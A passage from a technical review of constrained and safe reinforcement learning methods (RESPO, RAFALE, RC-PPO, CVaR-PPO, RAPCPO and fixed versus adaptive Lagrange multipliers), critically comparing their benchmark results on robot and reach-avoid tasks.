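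FAC also became very cautious on the two Safety Gym tasks, where its average multiplier grew to as much as nine times RESPO's. Ganai and colleagues also tested RCRL with the learned REF, keeping V_h as its measure of danger. This version achieved fairly high returns but incurred very high costs, so the REF alone does not explain RESPO's results, which also depend on the sum of costs.

The test of learning speeds used the car's goal task and the point robot's button task. Making the REF learn ten times faster or slower cut the return by about half and left the cost roughly unchanged. Making it learn a hundred times faster or slower cut the return to almost nothing. Ganai and colleagues explain that a fast REF describes the current policy instead of the safest one, and that a slow REF gives λ time to grow too large.

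Even the two smaller changes break the required order. At ten times the usual rate, the REF learns faster than the policy, and at a tenth it learns more slowly than λ. The permitted range, from 0.00005 to 0.0003, spans only a factor of six, and the experiments include only one value inside it. The results fit the theory, but they also show that RESPO replaces the choice of a cost limit with another setting that must be chosen carefully.

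In the last experiment, two drones passed through a tunnel one at a time. They had to avoid the walls and stay more than 0.5 metres apart. Preferably, they would also remain within 0.8 metres of each other for communication. The two hard constraints had separate REFs, p₁ for the walls and p₂ for the distance between the drones. Ganai and colleagues nested the objectives so that 1 − p₁ multiplies everything except the part that minimises wall collisions. Inside it, 1 − p₂ multiplies the reward and the communication constraint. When a wall collision is certain, p₁ is 1 and only the part that minimises wall collisions remains.

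RESPO's drones reached their goals without touching the walls, though they briefly came too close to each other and later drifted too far apart. The drones hit the walls with PPO-Lagrangian, RCRL and FAC, which simply added up the penalties. The results are plotted flight paths without success rates, so they illustrate how nesting sets priorities but give little evidence of reliability.

### RESPO as a baseline in 2026

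*Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) compared RESPO with four other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Herbert also co-wrote the RESPO paper. The 2026 paper's own method, RAFALE, uses a flow policy, a network that turns random noise into an action and can represent several separate groups of good actions. RAFALE adjusts λ by integral control based on measured episode costs, with a small proportional term on one task, and adds a quadratic penalty when an action's estimated cost is high.

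They ran the official RESPO code with a cost limit of 10, or 25 on the car's goal task, instead of zero. They do not explain where the limit enters the update. If the code subtracts the limit from the cost, λ can fall instead of only growing. RESPO's final costs on HalfCheetah and Walker2d were close to 10, which is consistent with this interpretation.

Each cell gives the return and the cost. Cells in two of the columns then give how many of the five seeds ended within the limit.

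| Task (limit) | RESPO after 9–10 million steps | RESPO after as many steps as RAFALE | RAFALE after 1–3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer (10) | 36 / 7.5 / 5 | 17 / 16.6 | 93 / 5.4 / 5 |
| HalfCheetah (10) | 2,344 / 9.8 / 2 | 434 / 1.9 | 3,025 / 3.5 / 4 |
| Hopper (10) | 1,073 / 3.1 / 4 | 776 / 0.5 | 1,655 / 0.3 / 5 |
| Walker2d (10) | 2,925 / 10.6 / 2 | 373 / 1.2 | 3,177 / 1.3 / 5 |
| Ant (10) | 1,950 / 5.6 / 5 | 117 / 0.7 | 3,427 / 4.4 / 5 |
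| Humanoid (10) | 5,380 / 1.5 / 5 | 916 / 0.3 | 6,513 / 3.2 / 5 |
| Car, goal (25) | 20.0 / 20.8 / 4 | 3.3 / 38.8 | 18.3 / 20.7 / 5 |

RESPO's average cost was within the limit on six of the seven tasks, but only 27 of its 35 runs met the limit. On HalfCheetah, three of the five final policies exceeded the limit of 10, even though the average was 9.8. RAFALE met the limit in 34 runs.

RCRL, by contrast, met the limit on average on only two tasks, but 28 of its runs complied, one more than RESPO's. Its average cost on HalfCheetah was 195 although four of the five seeds had costs of at most 10, so the fifth must have had a cost above 930. RESPO's failures on these tasks were milder. Two other methods with quadratic penalties, CAL and ALGD, had 22 compliant runs each.

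RESPO learned much more slowly than RAFALE. After equal numbers of steps, it had less than a fifth of RAFALE's return on six of the seven tasks. Much of this difference probably comes from the underlying algorithm, because RESPO discards its experience after each policy update while RAFALE stores and reuses it. Even with up to ten times as many steps, RESPO had a lower return than RAFALE on all six running and swimming tasks, but it had the highest return of all five methods on the car's goal task.

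The flow policy does not seem to be the main reason for the gap in return. When Li and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary single-peaked Gaussian policy on three tasks, the returns were 1,408 on Hopper, 3,151 on Walker2d and 6,510 on Humanoid, all still higher than RESPO's. On each task, four of the five seeds stayed within the limit.

Another experiment compared training with and without the quadratic penalty, keeping the flow policy and the rule for λ the same. The penalty reduced the total excess cost over training from 241 to 92 on Hopper and from 84 to 20 on Walker2d, but barely changed it on Humanoid. This adds to the evidence from the APPO and CSPO experiments that a quadratic term dampens violations during training.

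The comparison between RESPO and RAFALE favours RAFALE in one respect, because RAFALE's settings for λ differed between tasks, while RESPO ran with its official settings except for some changes on Humanoid. RAFALE's caps on λ ranged from 0.5 to 16.5, and its starting value on the swimming task was 0.3999828. PPO-Lagrangian was not a baseline, so the results do not show whether the REF improves on a plain multiplier at the same positive limit.

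Two other studies from 2026 kept RESPO's limit at zero. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, ran it for 10 million steps on two speed-limited tasks, and its return was far below the other methods' after the same number of steps. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) allowed most of its baselines a cost of 25 but required zero from RESPO. A lower return under the stricter requirement could reflect the trade-off between return and cost as much as the quality of the method.

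## CPPO, RESPO and fixed weights on reach-avoid tasks

In the tasks so far, the agent earned as much reward as it could while keeping a cost under a limit. A delivery drone has a different problem. It must reach its destination without hitting a building, and of all the routes that do this, it should take the one that uses the least energy. So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, call this a minimum-cost reach-avoid problem. If c_t is the energy cost of step t and T is the step at which the agent first reaches the goal, the policy should

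minimise c_0 + c_1 + … + c_{T−1},

subject to reaching the goal at step T and never entering an unsafe state on the way.

The aim is the lowest possible cost, so there is no cost limit to choose. The time step T depends on the policy, and the agent only has to be at the goal at step T. A CMDP adds up rewards and costs over a whole episode, so it cannot express this problem directly.

### Recasting the problem as a CMDP

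To test constrained methods, So and colleagues swapped the roles of the goal and the cost. In their version, reaching the goal earns a reward, the energy cost has to stay under a threshold, and a second constraint forbids unsafe states. The designer has to choose the threshold, which was not part of the original problem.

A small example, adapted from one in their appendix, shows how much depends on it. A robot starts equally often at a near and a far position. From the near start, it can go to one goal at a cost of 10 or to another at a cost of 20. From the far start, it can reach a goal at a cost of 30 or give up at no cost. The right policy takes the cheaper goal from the near start and pays 30 from the far one, for an average cost of 20. If every goal pays a reward of 20, the recast problem has these solutions:

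| Limit on average cost | Best policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | any policy that always reaches a goal, including wasteful ones | 100% |
| 20 | the right policy | 100% |
| 6.7 | cheap goal from the near start, usually gives up from the far one | 56% |
| 2 | none, because the near start alone contributes 5 | – |

Only a limit of 20 singles out the right policy, and 20 is the answer to the original problem.

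A fixed weight is less demanding here. Any weight between 0 and 2/3 gives the right policy, because the far goal is then worth its cost and the lower-cost near goal is preferred to the higher-cost one. More generally, suppose the environment is deterministic, nothing is discounted, the penalty for unsafe states is large enough and every goal gives the same reward R. Then any positive weight below R/c_max works, where c_max is the highest cost that any start requires.

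With different rewards, So and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. Their lower-cost near goal gives a reward of only 10, while the other two goals still give 20. The agent takes the lower-cost near goal only if the weight is above 1, and goes to the far goal only if it is below 2/3, so no weight does both. A cost limit of 20 also fails, because the agent gets more reward by taking the higher-cost near goal every time and the far goal two thirds of the time. That policy has an average reward of 16.67 (the paper prints 23.33), compared with 15 for the right one.

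They acknowledge that other rewards would fix the problem in the example, but argue that choosing them requires knowing the optimal policy. Giving every goal the same reward requires no such knowledge, and their own experiments did this, with a reward of 20. The example is therefore evidence against unequal goal rewards more than against weights in general.

### Adaptive and fixed weights on the pendulum

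The experiments covered six simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, steering a point robot, flying a fixed-wing aircraft, flying a quadrotor through a windy city, and moving a hopping robot and a running robot past obstacles. RC-PPO, So and colleagues' own method, uses no multiplier. They compared it with RESPO, constraint-controlled PPO (which they call CPPO), and both PPO and SAC with fixed weights of 0.1 and 10.

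The experiments ran constraint-controlled PPO (CPPO) and RESPO at three cost limits, set at a tenth, a third and all of RC-PPO's average cost. RESPO's results are reported only for the middle limit, where it did best.

All the baselines rarely reached the goal when reaching it was the only source of reward. To address this, So and colleagues added a reward for moving closer, which in theory leaves the best policy unchanged. The methods that weighted cost heavily still often failed to reach the goal, and the others reached it at a higher cost than RC-PPO. The appendix gives exact figures for the pendulum. Its last test added random noise to the policy's actions. The table omits the costs of methods that often failed. Contrastive RL is a goal-reaching method that ignores cost.

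| Method | Reach rate | Cost | Cost with large noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC-PPO | 100% | 35.3 | 132.9 |
| RESPO, middle limit | 100% | 92.0 | 179.2 |
| PPO, weight 0.1 | 100% | 97.7 | 150.2 |
| SAC, weight 0.1 | 100% | 156.3 | 270.5 |
| Constraint-controlled PPO, high limit | 100% | 212.7 | 298.4 |
| Constraint-controlled PPO, middle limit | 100% | 223.2 | 209.0 |
| Contrastive RL | 100% | 228.3 | 261.1 |
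| Constraint-controlled PPO, low limit | 67% | – | – |
| PPO, weight 10 | 31% | – | – |
| SAC, weight 10 | 21% | – | – |

On the pendulum task, a fixed weight of 0.1 did about as well as RESPO without noise and better with large noise. Without noise, its cost was less than half that of constraint-controlled PPO. The weight was not tuned for the pendulum, since the same two fixed weights were used for every task.

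At a weight of 10, the agent gives up from most starts because a goal worth 20 justifies a cost of at most 2. At a weight of 0.1, the goal justifies a cost of up to 200, but the lowest-cost route may still not score best because the rewards were discounted at 0.99 per step. Arriving at step 100 instead of step 50 lowers the value of the goal from 12.1 to 7.3, a loss equal to about 48 units of cost at this weight. RC-PPO's low-cost solution was slow because it swung the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. Discounting pushes a weighted sum towards faster, higher-cost swings.

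The results for constraint-controlled PPO are harder to explain. If RC-PPO's 35.3 is the average that set the limits, the high limit was about 35 and the middle one about 12. Constraint-controlled PPO had a cost of 213 under the high limit and 223 under the middle one, so tightening the limit to a third did not reduce the cost. Both figures are nearly as high as the cost of the method that ignores the constraint.

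The limit applied to discounted costs, which accounts for some of the gap, but discounting would reduce an evenly spread cost to a sixth only if the episode lasted about 600 steps. The figures also do not fit the controller's stated settings. With a proportional gain of 1, an excess of 50 would raise λ to at least 50, and a goal worth 20 would then not justify a cost above 0.4. The code may have scaled the costs or capped λ, or the table may measure cost differently from the constraint. The table labels its figures "additional cumulative cost", and they imply that RC-PPO saves 62% over RESPO, while the abstract puts its largest saving at 57%. Whatever the explanation, these runs are poor evidence of what a working PID controller would do.

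### RESPO and constraint-controlled PPO at the same limit

At the middle limit, RESPO's cost on the pendulum was 92 and constraint-controlled PPO's was 223. According to So and colleagues, RESPO's costs are lower because reachability analysis helps it satisfy constraints. The pendulum results cannot support that explanation, because this task has no unsafe region. There are no violations to predict, so RESPO's p(s) should be zero everywhere, which leaves only a multiplier updated by gradient ascent.

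The estimate does not directly favour energy savings on the other tasks either. With two constraints, RESPO's penalised objective for a state becomes

(1 − p)[V − λ_c(C_energy − d) − λ_f C_unsafe] − p C_unsafe,

where λ_c and λ_f are the multipliers for energy and for unsafe states. Both the reward and the energy cost have the factor 1 − p, so the weight of energy relative to reward is λ_c whatever the value of p. A higher p only gives more priority to avoiding unsafe states. That could change the energy used indirectly, for example by leading the agent along a different route. So and colleagues themselves note in the appendix that RESPO still has trouble balancing energy against reward.

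The two methods also differed in how they updated λ. RESPO used gradient ascent, while constraint-controlled PPO used a controller with proportional, integral and derivative gains of 1, 0.0001 and 1. The RESPO runs also followed the original RESPO implementation. Measuring the effect of the reachability estimate would require running RESPO with p fixed at zero and everything else unchanged.

### Carrying the budget in the state

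RC-PPO avoids the trade-off between reward and cost by giving the policy a budget. It adds two numbers to the state x. The first, y, is −1 until the agent enters an unsafe state and 1 from then on. The second, z, is the remaining budget, which starts at z_0 and falls by the cost of each step. The agent succeeds if at some step

max{g(x), Cy, −z} ≤ 0,

where g(x) is zero or negative only at the goal and C is a positive constant. All three terms must be zero or negative at the same time, so the agent must be at the goal, must have stayed safe and must not have overspent. In a weighted sum, a large energy saving can make up for missing the goal. In a maximum it cannot.

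Training has two phases:

1. Each episode starts with a random budget from a range that the designer sets. The policy network receives the remaining budget as an input, so it learns a whole family of behaviours. On the pendulum, small budgets led to policies that saved energy and never reached the goal, and large ones to fast, expensive swings.
2. RC-PPO makes the policy deterministic by always taking the most likely action, and retrains the value network to predict whether that policy succeeds. It then searches for the smallest sufficient budget from each state.

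The search is a bisection. Suppose a drone needs 22 units of energy and the search range is 0 to 64. A budget of 32 is enough, 16 is too little, 24 is enough and 20 is too little, so four tests narrow the answer to between 20 and 24. A second network can learn the results in advance, so the drone does not need to run the search in flight.

In the example with two starts, this search would return 10 for the near start and 30 for the far one. According to So and colleagues, such separate limits also repair the recast CMDP, but the designer would have to know them beforehand. FAC's multiplier network does not solve this problem, because it gives each state its own multiplier but applies the same limit to all of them.

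The method's theory requires a deterministic environment. Two policies that miss the goal can have the same value even if only one is unsafe. Discounting can also make a success look like a failure, because it mixes large positive values from early in the episode into the final result. So and colleagues prove that this does not happen if γ is close enough to 1 and every successful state scores clearly below zero, and they set g to −300 at the goal to create that gap. However, the maximum also contains −z, which is close to zero when the budget is only just sufficient. The gap is therefore missing where the search has to be accurate, so the search may return budgets that are somewhat too large.

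### A grid of fixed weights

RC-PPO's advantage might simply reflect badly chosen settings for the other methods. To check, So and colleagues trained PPO with a grid of fixed coefficients. The reward at each step was

R at the goal, −P anywhere else, minus β times the cost.

The experiments used five values of R from 2 to 20,000, five values of P from 1 to 10,000 and three values of β (0.1, 1 and 10). RC-PPO had a better combination of reach rate and cost than every point on the frontier formed by these runs.

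This is much stronger evidence than the comparison with two fixed weights, but many of the grid's 75 combinations are redundant, because multiplying R, P and β by the same factor does not change the best policy. If each value of P is ten times the last (the paper prints 10,000 twice and omits 1,000), only 43 combinations differ in more than scale. Tenfold steps are also coarse. In the square-root example, the cost varied with the inverse square of the weight, so a tenfold change in the weight would change the cost a hundredfold.

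Every combination also penalised the agent for each step it spent away from the goal. Together with discounting, this discourages slow routes, which on the pendulum were the low-cost ones. The search did not include P = 0 or other discount factors, but less discounting may not be an easy fix. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* reports that similar baselines did significantly worse with a discount factor of 0.999 than with 0.99.

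Most of this evidence counts against the recast problem rather than adaptive multipliers, since a multiplier can at best enforce the limit it is given. If RC-PPO's solution was close to optimal, no policy could reach the goal every time at a third or a tenth of its cost, so even a perfect controller would have met those limits only by failing from some starting states. The high limit is the exception, because RC-PPO's result showed that it was roughly achievable. Constraint-controlled PPO's cost on the pendulum was apparently about six times that limit, which points to a problem with the controller or its settings. A fixed weight has no limit to meet, but discounting and the charge for time distorted its trade-off as well.

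### CVaR-PPO: raising the worst returns

CVaR-PPO, the other algorithm called CPPO, is a baseline in the next set of reach-avoid experiments. It constrains the average return of the worst episodes, known as the CVaR, to meet a threshold. Suppose five episodes have returns of 100, 90, 80, 70 and 10, for an average of 70. At a confidence level α of 0.6, the CVaR is the average of the worst 40% of episodes. The worst two returns are 70 and 10, so the CVaR is 40. A second policy with returns of 75, 70, 65, 60 and 55 has a lower average of 65 but a higher CVaR of 57.5. If the threshold is 50, only the second policy is acceptable.

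Ying and colleagues calculate this average with a cut-off η, which the algorithm learns:

CVaR = maximum over η of η − E[max(0, η − D)]/(1 − α),

where D is the return of an episode. For the first policy, take η = 70. Only one episode falls below it, by 60, so the average shortfall over the five episodes is 12. Dividing by 0.4 gives 30, and 70 − 30 is again 40.

After each batch of episodes, the algorithm makes these updates:

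- It lowers η if more than a share 1 − α of the returns are at or below it, and raises η if fewer are.
- It raises λ in proportion to the threshold minus the estimated CVaR, and lowers λ if the CVaR is above the threshold.
- It improves the policy with PPO, and subtracts λ(η − D)/(1 − α) from the return of every episode below η.

With a threshold of 50 and a learning rate of 0.01, the first policy's shortfall of 10 raises λ by 0.1. If λ started at zero, the worst episode then receives a penalty of 0.1 × 60/0.4 = 15, so it counts as −5 instead of 10. The other four episodes count as before. (The detailed pseudocode subtracts the gradient of PPO's reward objective, which would lower the return, so it probably contains a sign error.)

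Ying and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold makes no sense while the policy is still improving. They set the threshold to the average return of the worst episodes in the previous batch, using a larger share of episodes than the constraint does. If the constraint covers the worst fifth of episodes and the threshold averages the worst two fifths, the five returns above give a CVaR of 10 and a threshold of 40 for the next batch. The average of the worst two episodes is never below the worst one, so a policy whose returns stay the same can meet this constraint only if its two worst returns are equal. Otherwise λ keeps rising until the bad episodes improve enough from one batch to the next. RESPO's multiplier also rises whenever violations continue, but in this method the designer never states a level that counts as safe.

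The reason for constraining bad episodes comes from a bound on how much a policy can lose when its environment changes. Ying and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

2γ/(1 − γ) × (change in the transition probabilities) × (value of the best state − value of the worst state).

A similar bound, with an extra term, applies when the agent receives wrong observations. Raising the value of the worst state narrows the range and so tightens both bounds. But values are hard to estimate accurately, and concentrating on a single worst state makes the agent too pessimistic, so CPPO constrains the worst returns instead. The bound for changed transition probabilities is loose. With γ = 0.99 its first factor is 198, so a 1% change in those probabilities permits a loss of nearly twice the range.

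They trained ten policies per task on five simulated robots. These are the mean returns and standard deviations:

| Robot | PPO | CVaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,372 ± 301 | 3,515 ± 247 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,245 ± 947 | 3,681 ± 1,121 |
| Walker2d | 2,946 ± 944 | 3,194 ± 648 |
| Swimmer | 122 ± 8 | 183 ± 46 |
| Hopper | 2,726 ± 886 | 3,145 ± 158 |

CVaR-PPO had the higher mean return on all five tasks, although the constraint can only lower the best achievable return. Penalising bad episodes seems to have helped the agent learn. Results became more consistent between runs on Hopper and Walker2d, but less so on Swimmer and HalfCheetah.

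Ying and colleagues tested robustness in three ways. They trained robots at their normal mass and then made them heavier or lighter, added random noise to the observations, and shifted each observation in a direction calculated to harm performance. Every method lost more return as the disturbance grew. CVaR-PPO did best on Swimmer and Hopper in all three tests, and on HalfCheetah in the third. But it already had a higher return on these robots before any disturbance, which accounts for part of its lead. Two weaker methods, plain policy gradient and an earlier CVaR method, lost little return because they had learned so little.

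The experiments support penalising bad episodes, but they did not include a fixed λ, so they give no evidence that the penalty has to adapt.

### RAPCPO and a tail constraint on energy

RAPCPO, proposed in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, extends the reach-avoid problem to random environments and has no multiplier. The designer sets a minimum probability of success, 0.5 in the main experiments. In states where the estimated probability is at least that high, RAPCPO lowers the cost and improves the chance of success together. If the gradients for these two goals conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other. In all other states, it only tries to improve the chance of success.

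Discounting makes the estimated success probability too low. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time but always takes 500 steps, a discount factor of 0.999 reduces the learned value to about 0.485, below the required 0.5. RAPCPO corrects for this by learning the average discount from successful episodes, here about 0.606, and dividing the learned value by it to recover the 80%.

The baselines included RESPO, PPO with a fixed weight of 0.1 and CVaR-PPO. RAPCPO's own average cost set the cost limit for the constrained methods, just as RC-PPO's had in 2024. The table gives the average cost per episode and the share of episodes that reached the goal safely. The shares are calculated from the published average costs of successful, failed and all episodes. For RAPCPO, they are within four percentage points of the paper's stated success rates.

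| Task | RAPCPO | RC-PPO | RESPO | PPO, weight 0.1 | CVaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 61.5 / 79% | 108.3 / 76% | 132.6 / 80% | 236.2 / 72% | 97.4 / 45% |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 36.8 / 89% | 56.7 / 87% | 77.8 / 92% | 202.6 / 82% | 51.4 / 45% |
| Hopper | 43.2 / 91% | 65.2 / 92% | 73.4 / 95% | 106.5 / 85% | 68.8 / 52% |
| HalfCheetah | 42.7 / 78% | 71.5 / 77% | 82.3 / 84% | 121.9 / 75% | 57.2 / 37% |

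RESPO had a lower cost and a higher success rate than the fixed weight on all four tasks. In 2024, the two had performed almost equally on the pendulum. The new experiments tested only one fixed weight, so they don't show that RESPO would beat others. A somewhat higher weight would probably have saved energy.

RESPO reached the goal about as often as RAPCPO, but its costs were 1.7 to 2.2 times as high. RAPCPO's cost was also RESPO's limit, so RESPO appears to have exceeded its limit on every task. Discounting could explain this, because with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a cost spread evenly over 160 steps adds up to about half its undiscounted total.

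RC-PPO needed more training than RAPCPO. After equal training, it reached the goal in 62% of episodes with the point robot and 74% with the aircraft, compared with 78% and 89% for RAPCPO. RC-PPO was therefore also trained for twice as long, and the higher rates in the table match those longer runs better.

CVaR-PPO often failed to reach the goal, and its costs were low partly because it stayed in safe places. The paper calls it overly conservative when every state carries a cost, and contrasts this with avoiding unsafe regions, where only a few states do. If most episodes have no collisions, a limit on the worst tenth affects only a few of them. With energy use, every episode that reaches the goal has a cost, and the longest routes have the highest costs. An agent can avoid those costs by not attempting the difficult starts.

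The choice of limit made this worse. Suppose a policy's five episodes have costs of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. The policy exactly meets a limit of 60 on average, but its worst fifth, at 80, breaks that limit. RAPCPO itself would have failed a tail constraint set at its own average cost. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about CVaR-PPO at a limit that some successful policy could meet. It is also unclear exactly what the baseline constrained, because the paper describes it as limiting the CVaR of costs, whereas Ying and colleagues' algorithm constrains low returns.

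Sauté, another baseline, includes the remaining budget in the state, as RC-PPO does, but its success rates were even lower, between 35% and 43%. It gives every episode the same budget, here RAPCPO's average cost, so the agent cannot finish within budget from a start that needs more than that average. RC-PPO searches for a separate budget for each start.

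## Fixed and adaptive multipliers compared across cost limits

Most earlier comparisons searched fixed weights too coarsely to be likely to find the best one. RCPO's grid had a ten-thousandfold gap where the right weight probably lay, and the search against RC-PPO used tenfold steps. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used a much finer search. It trained a simulated point robot on four navigation tasks, with 25 weights per task and ten seeds per weight, and compared the best weight with gradient ascent. A revised version of March 2026, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, covers eight tasks at two cost limits each. The 2025 results favoured gradient ascent over fixed weights, but no method was best throughout in the 2026 version.

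### Four navigation tasks at a limit of 25

The robot's four tasks are moving in a circle, driving to goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box. Each run with a fixed weight lasted 10 million steps (500 epochs of 20,000). Spoor and colleagues averaged the return and cost over the last 5% of training and plotted both against the weight. They took λ* to be the weight at which the cost curve crosses 25.

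λ* increased from the circle task to the goal task to the button task, then dropped for box pushing, which they considered the hardest of the four. The difficulty of a task therefore gives a designer little help in guessing the weight. Part of the variation may come from units, because λ* grows in proportion to the rewards and the experiments did not correct for this.

Gradient ascent matched the return of the best fixed weight on the circle and goal tasks and exceeded it on the other two. If a weight fixed at λ* gives a lower return at the same cost, training has stopped short of the best policy, because no policy within the limit can earn more than the constrained optimum. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to how learning proceeds under each method. Their adaptive λ started at 0.001, so the robot first learned to earn reward and then corrected its cost. With the fixed weight, the full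 penalty applied from the first step, and the robot learned more slowly and cautiously.

This supports the argument of Tessler and colleagues that a weight suited to the end of training can be too high at the beginning. But the box-pushing runs had not fully converged, so on that task gradient ascent may only have learned faster. The experiments also don't show whether the robot benefited from feedback or just from a low starting weight. Training with a weight of zero for a while and then switching to λ* for the rest of the run could test this.

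With gradient ascent at limits of 10, 25, 50, 100, 150 and 200, the cost approached the limit in every case, and tighter limits generally led to lower returns. The same learning rate for λ therefore worked across a twentyfold range.

### PI control in the 2025 version

A second experiment compared gradient ascent with PI control over longer runs, using six seeds. The best return in the table is the highest reached while the cost was within the limit of 25. The violation figure is the share of training time spent above the limit, counted from when the cost first reached it.

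| Task | Gradient ascent: best return | Time in violation | PI control: best return | Time in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | – | – |
| Buttons | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Box pushing | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

PI control made λ much steadier on all four tasks, but it reduced violations on only two. On the goal task, the cost never fell to the limit.

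The violation figures exclude the period before the cost first reached 25, so a slow controller can spend millions of steps above the limit and still score well. Like the violation rates in the ADRC experiments, they also penalise controllers that hold the cost accurately at the limit. When the average cost is exactly 25, noise pushes the measured cost over the limit about half the time, so the 44.7% and 47.3% under gradient ascent are close to what accurate control would produce. The size of the violations would have been more informative.

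Spoor and colleagues question whether violations during training should matter much for Lagrangian methods, which approach the limit only gradually. They suggest deploying the best policy found during training instead of the last one. This is reasonable for training in simulation, but if a policy is chosen for its high return and low measured cost, both will be partly due to luck, so the designer would need to measure its cost again on new episodes before relying on it.

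### Eight tasks at two limits

The revised version added robots with speed limits, such as HalfCheetah, and made several other changes:

| | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 4 | 8 |
| Limits in the main comparison | 25 on every task | two per task |
| Fixed weights per task | 25 | 25 |
| Seeds | 10, but 6 for PI control | 10 |
| Starting value of λ | 0.001 | 1.0 |

The revised study took 2,480 training runs, of which the fixed weights account for 2,000 (25 weights, ten seeds and eight tasks). Eight tasks at two limits give 16 comparisons:

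| | Gradient ascent | PI control | Fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which the paper marks it as best | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Comparisons in which its mean cost exceeds the limit | 4 | 7 | 7 |

In the remaining comparison, the paper marks no method as best.

Gradient ascent and PI control are practically tied for best method. Gradient ascent stayed within the limit in 12 of 16 comparisons, and the other two methods did so in nine each. With only 16 comparisons, a gap of three would be common even if all three methods complied equally often in the long run. Two limits on the same task are also not fully independent tests.

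Like the violation figures from 2025, the second row counts violations without giving their size. Seven violations out of 16 could therefore mean accurate control or serious failures.

In 2025, gradient ascent had the advantage of starting almost unpenalised. The 2026 comparison also starts λ higher, at 1.0, so the agent is penalised for cost from the beginning and the comparison no longer tests whether this advantage exists.

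### How the slope of the frontier affects the choice of limit

The same task can be an easy or a hard test, depending on how steep the return-cost frontier is at the limit. Suppose the best return at cost limit c is 10√c. Lowering the limit from 100 to 81 reduces the best return from 100 to 90. Lowering it from 25 to 6, also a cut of 19, reduces the best return from 50 to about 24.5.

If a benchmark sets its limit where the frontier is nearly flat, the methods achieve similar returns, because even a very cautious one loses little. Where the frontier is steep, a method that exceeds the limit by 10 gains a lot of return by violating the constraint. If the limit is above the cost of the best unconstrained policy, the comparison mainly tests how quickly a method removes its penalty. A limit of 25, the usual choice since 2019, can therefore be strict on one task and loose on another, so the revised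 version of the study recommends a separate set of limits for each task.

The curvature of the frontier matters too, because it determines how accurately a fixed weight can control the cost. Consider two frontiers with a limit of 25:

- On 10√c, λ* is 1. A weight 5% too low gives a cost of 27.7, and one 5% too high gives 22.7.
- On 2c − 0.001c², the slope is 2 − 0.002c, so λ* is 1.95. A weight of 1.90 gives a cost of 50, and a weight of 2.00 gives a cost of zero.

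The second frontier is almost straight, so an error of less than 3% in the weight can move the cost anywhere from zero to twice the limit. On a completely straight frontier, every cost is equally good at λ*, as in the example with policies A and B.

Spoor and colleagues (2025) studied four navigation tasks that are close to this case. They found an almost linear relationship between return and cost, but could not tell whether it came from how the tasks define rewards and costs. They describe the curves as lacking a clear Pareto frontier, though a straight line is still a frontier if more return always requires more cost. Fixed weights control the cost badly on such a line. Gradient ascent has an advantage here because it corrects λ when the cost drifts.

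### The weight labelled optimal

In the 2026 comparison, policies trained with the "optimal" fixed weight often stayed far below the cost limit. On the tasks with speed limits, their mean cost was between 0.5 and 6.3, against a limit of 25. Their lower return therefore comes partly from staying so far below the limit, and the fixed weight's two wins out of 16 do not show how a fixed weight that used the full limit would compare.

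Such a weight may not exist on these tasks. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the mean cost over ten seeds was 284, with a standard deviation of 428. This suggests that runs with the same weight ended at opposite extremes. Seven seeds with a cost near zero and three with a cost near 930 would give almost exactly this mean and spread. None of those ten policies would be near the limit, although their average is fairly close to it.

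The same pattern would explain the very low costs at a limit of 25. If every run ends near zero or near 930, the mean over ten seeds is either close to zero or at least about 93. A finer grid of weights would not help, because the learned policy would still jump from one kind to the other. The mean cost hides this jump. For such a task, the share of seeds within the limit is more useful, because a designer deploys only one policy.

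The comparison covered only linear penalties. It left out exact penalties, which would have been the strongest fixed-weight alternative to an adaptive multiplier on a nearly straight frontier.

Finding the optimal weight took 250 runs per task. At 10 million steps per run, as in 2025, that is 2.5 billion steps. Gradient ascent needed only ten runs for each limit and used the same settings on every task, which is a practical advantage. But the 250 runs map the whole frontier and so provide a weight for any limit, while gradient ascent has to train again for each one. A designer who wanted a weight for a single limit would also need far fewer than 250 runs. Cost normally falls as the weight rises, so a search that halves the range each time could choose among 25 weights in at most five rounds, or 50 runs with ten seeds per round.

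### Adam and a slow controller

The two adaptive methods had very different update speeds in both versions' experiments. The gradient-ascent multiplier had a learning rate of 0.035, while PI control had proportional and integral gains of 0.0001. An excess cost of 25 adds 0.0025 per epoch to the integral part of λ under PI control, whereas it would add 0.875 to λ under the plain gradient rule.

However, the experiments used the OmniSafe library, which does not normally apply the plain rule. Its documentation gives that rule, but its source code (OmniSafe, 2023) passes the gradient to an optimiser that the user selects by name. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL*, report that in version 0.5 this optimiser is Adam, with a learning rate of 0.035. SafePO, a separate library with the same default learning rate and starting value, also uses Adam.

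Because Adam rescales each gradient by its recent size, λ's first step is 0.035 whatever the excess. In two of Tetteh and Fleming's driving runs, the first epoch's cost exceeded the limit by 45 in one and 150 in the other, yet λ moved from 0.001 to 0.036 in both. The table shows what λ would be after 50 epochs at a constant excess, starting from 0.001.

| Constant excess cost | Plain gradient rule | Adam | PI control |
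|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.006 |
| 25 | 43.8 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| 250 | 438 | 1.75 | 1.27 |

If Spoor and colleagues kept the usual optimiser, gradient ascent raised λ 14 times as fast as PI control when the cost exceeded its limit by 25. The two methods would raise λ equally fast only at an excess of 350.

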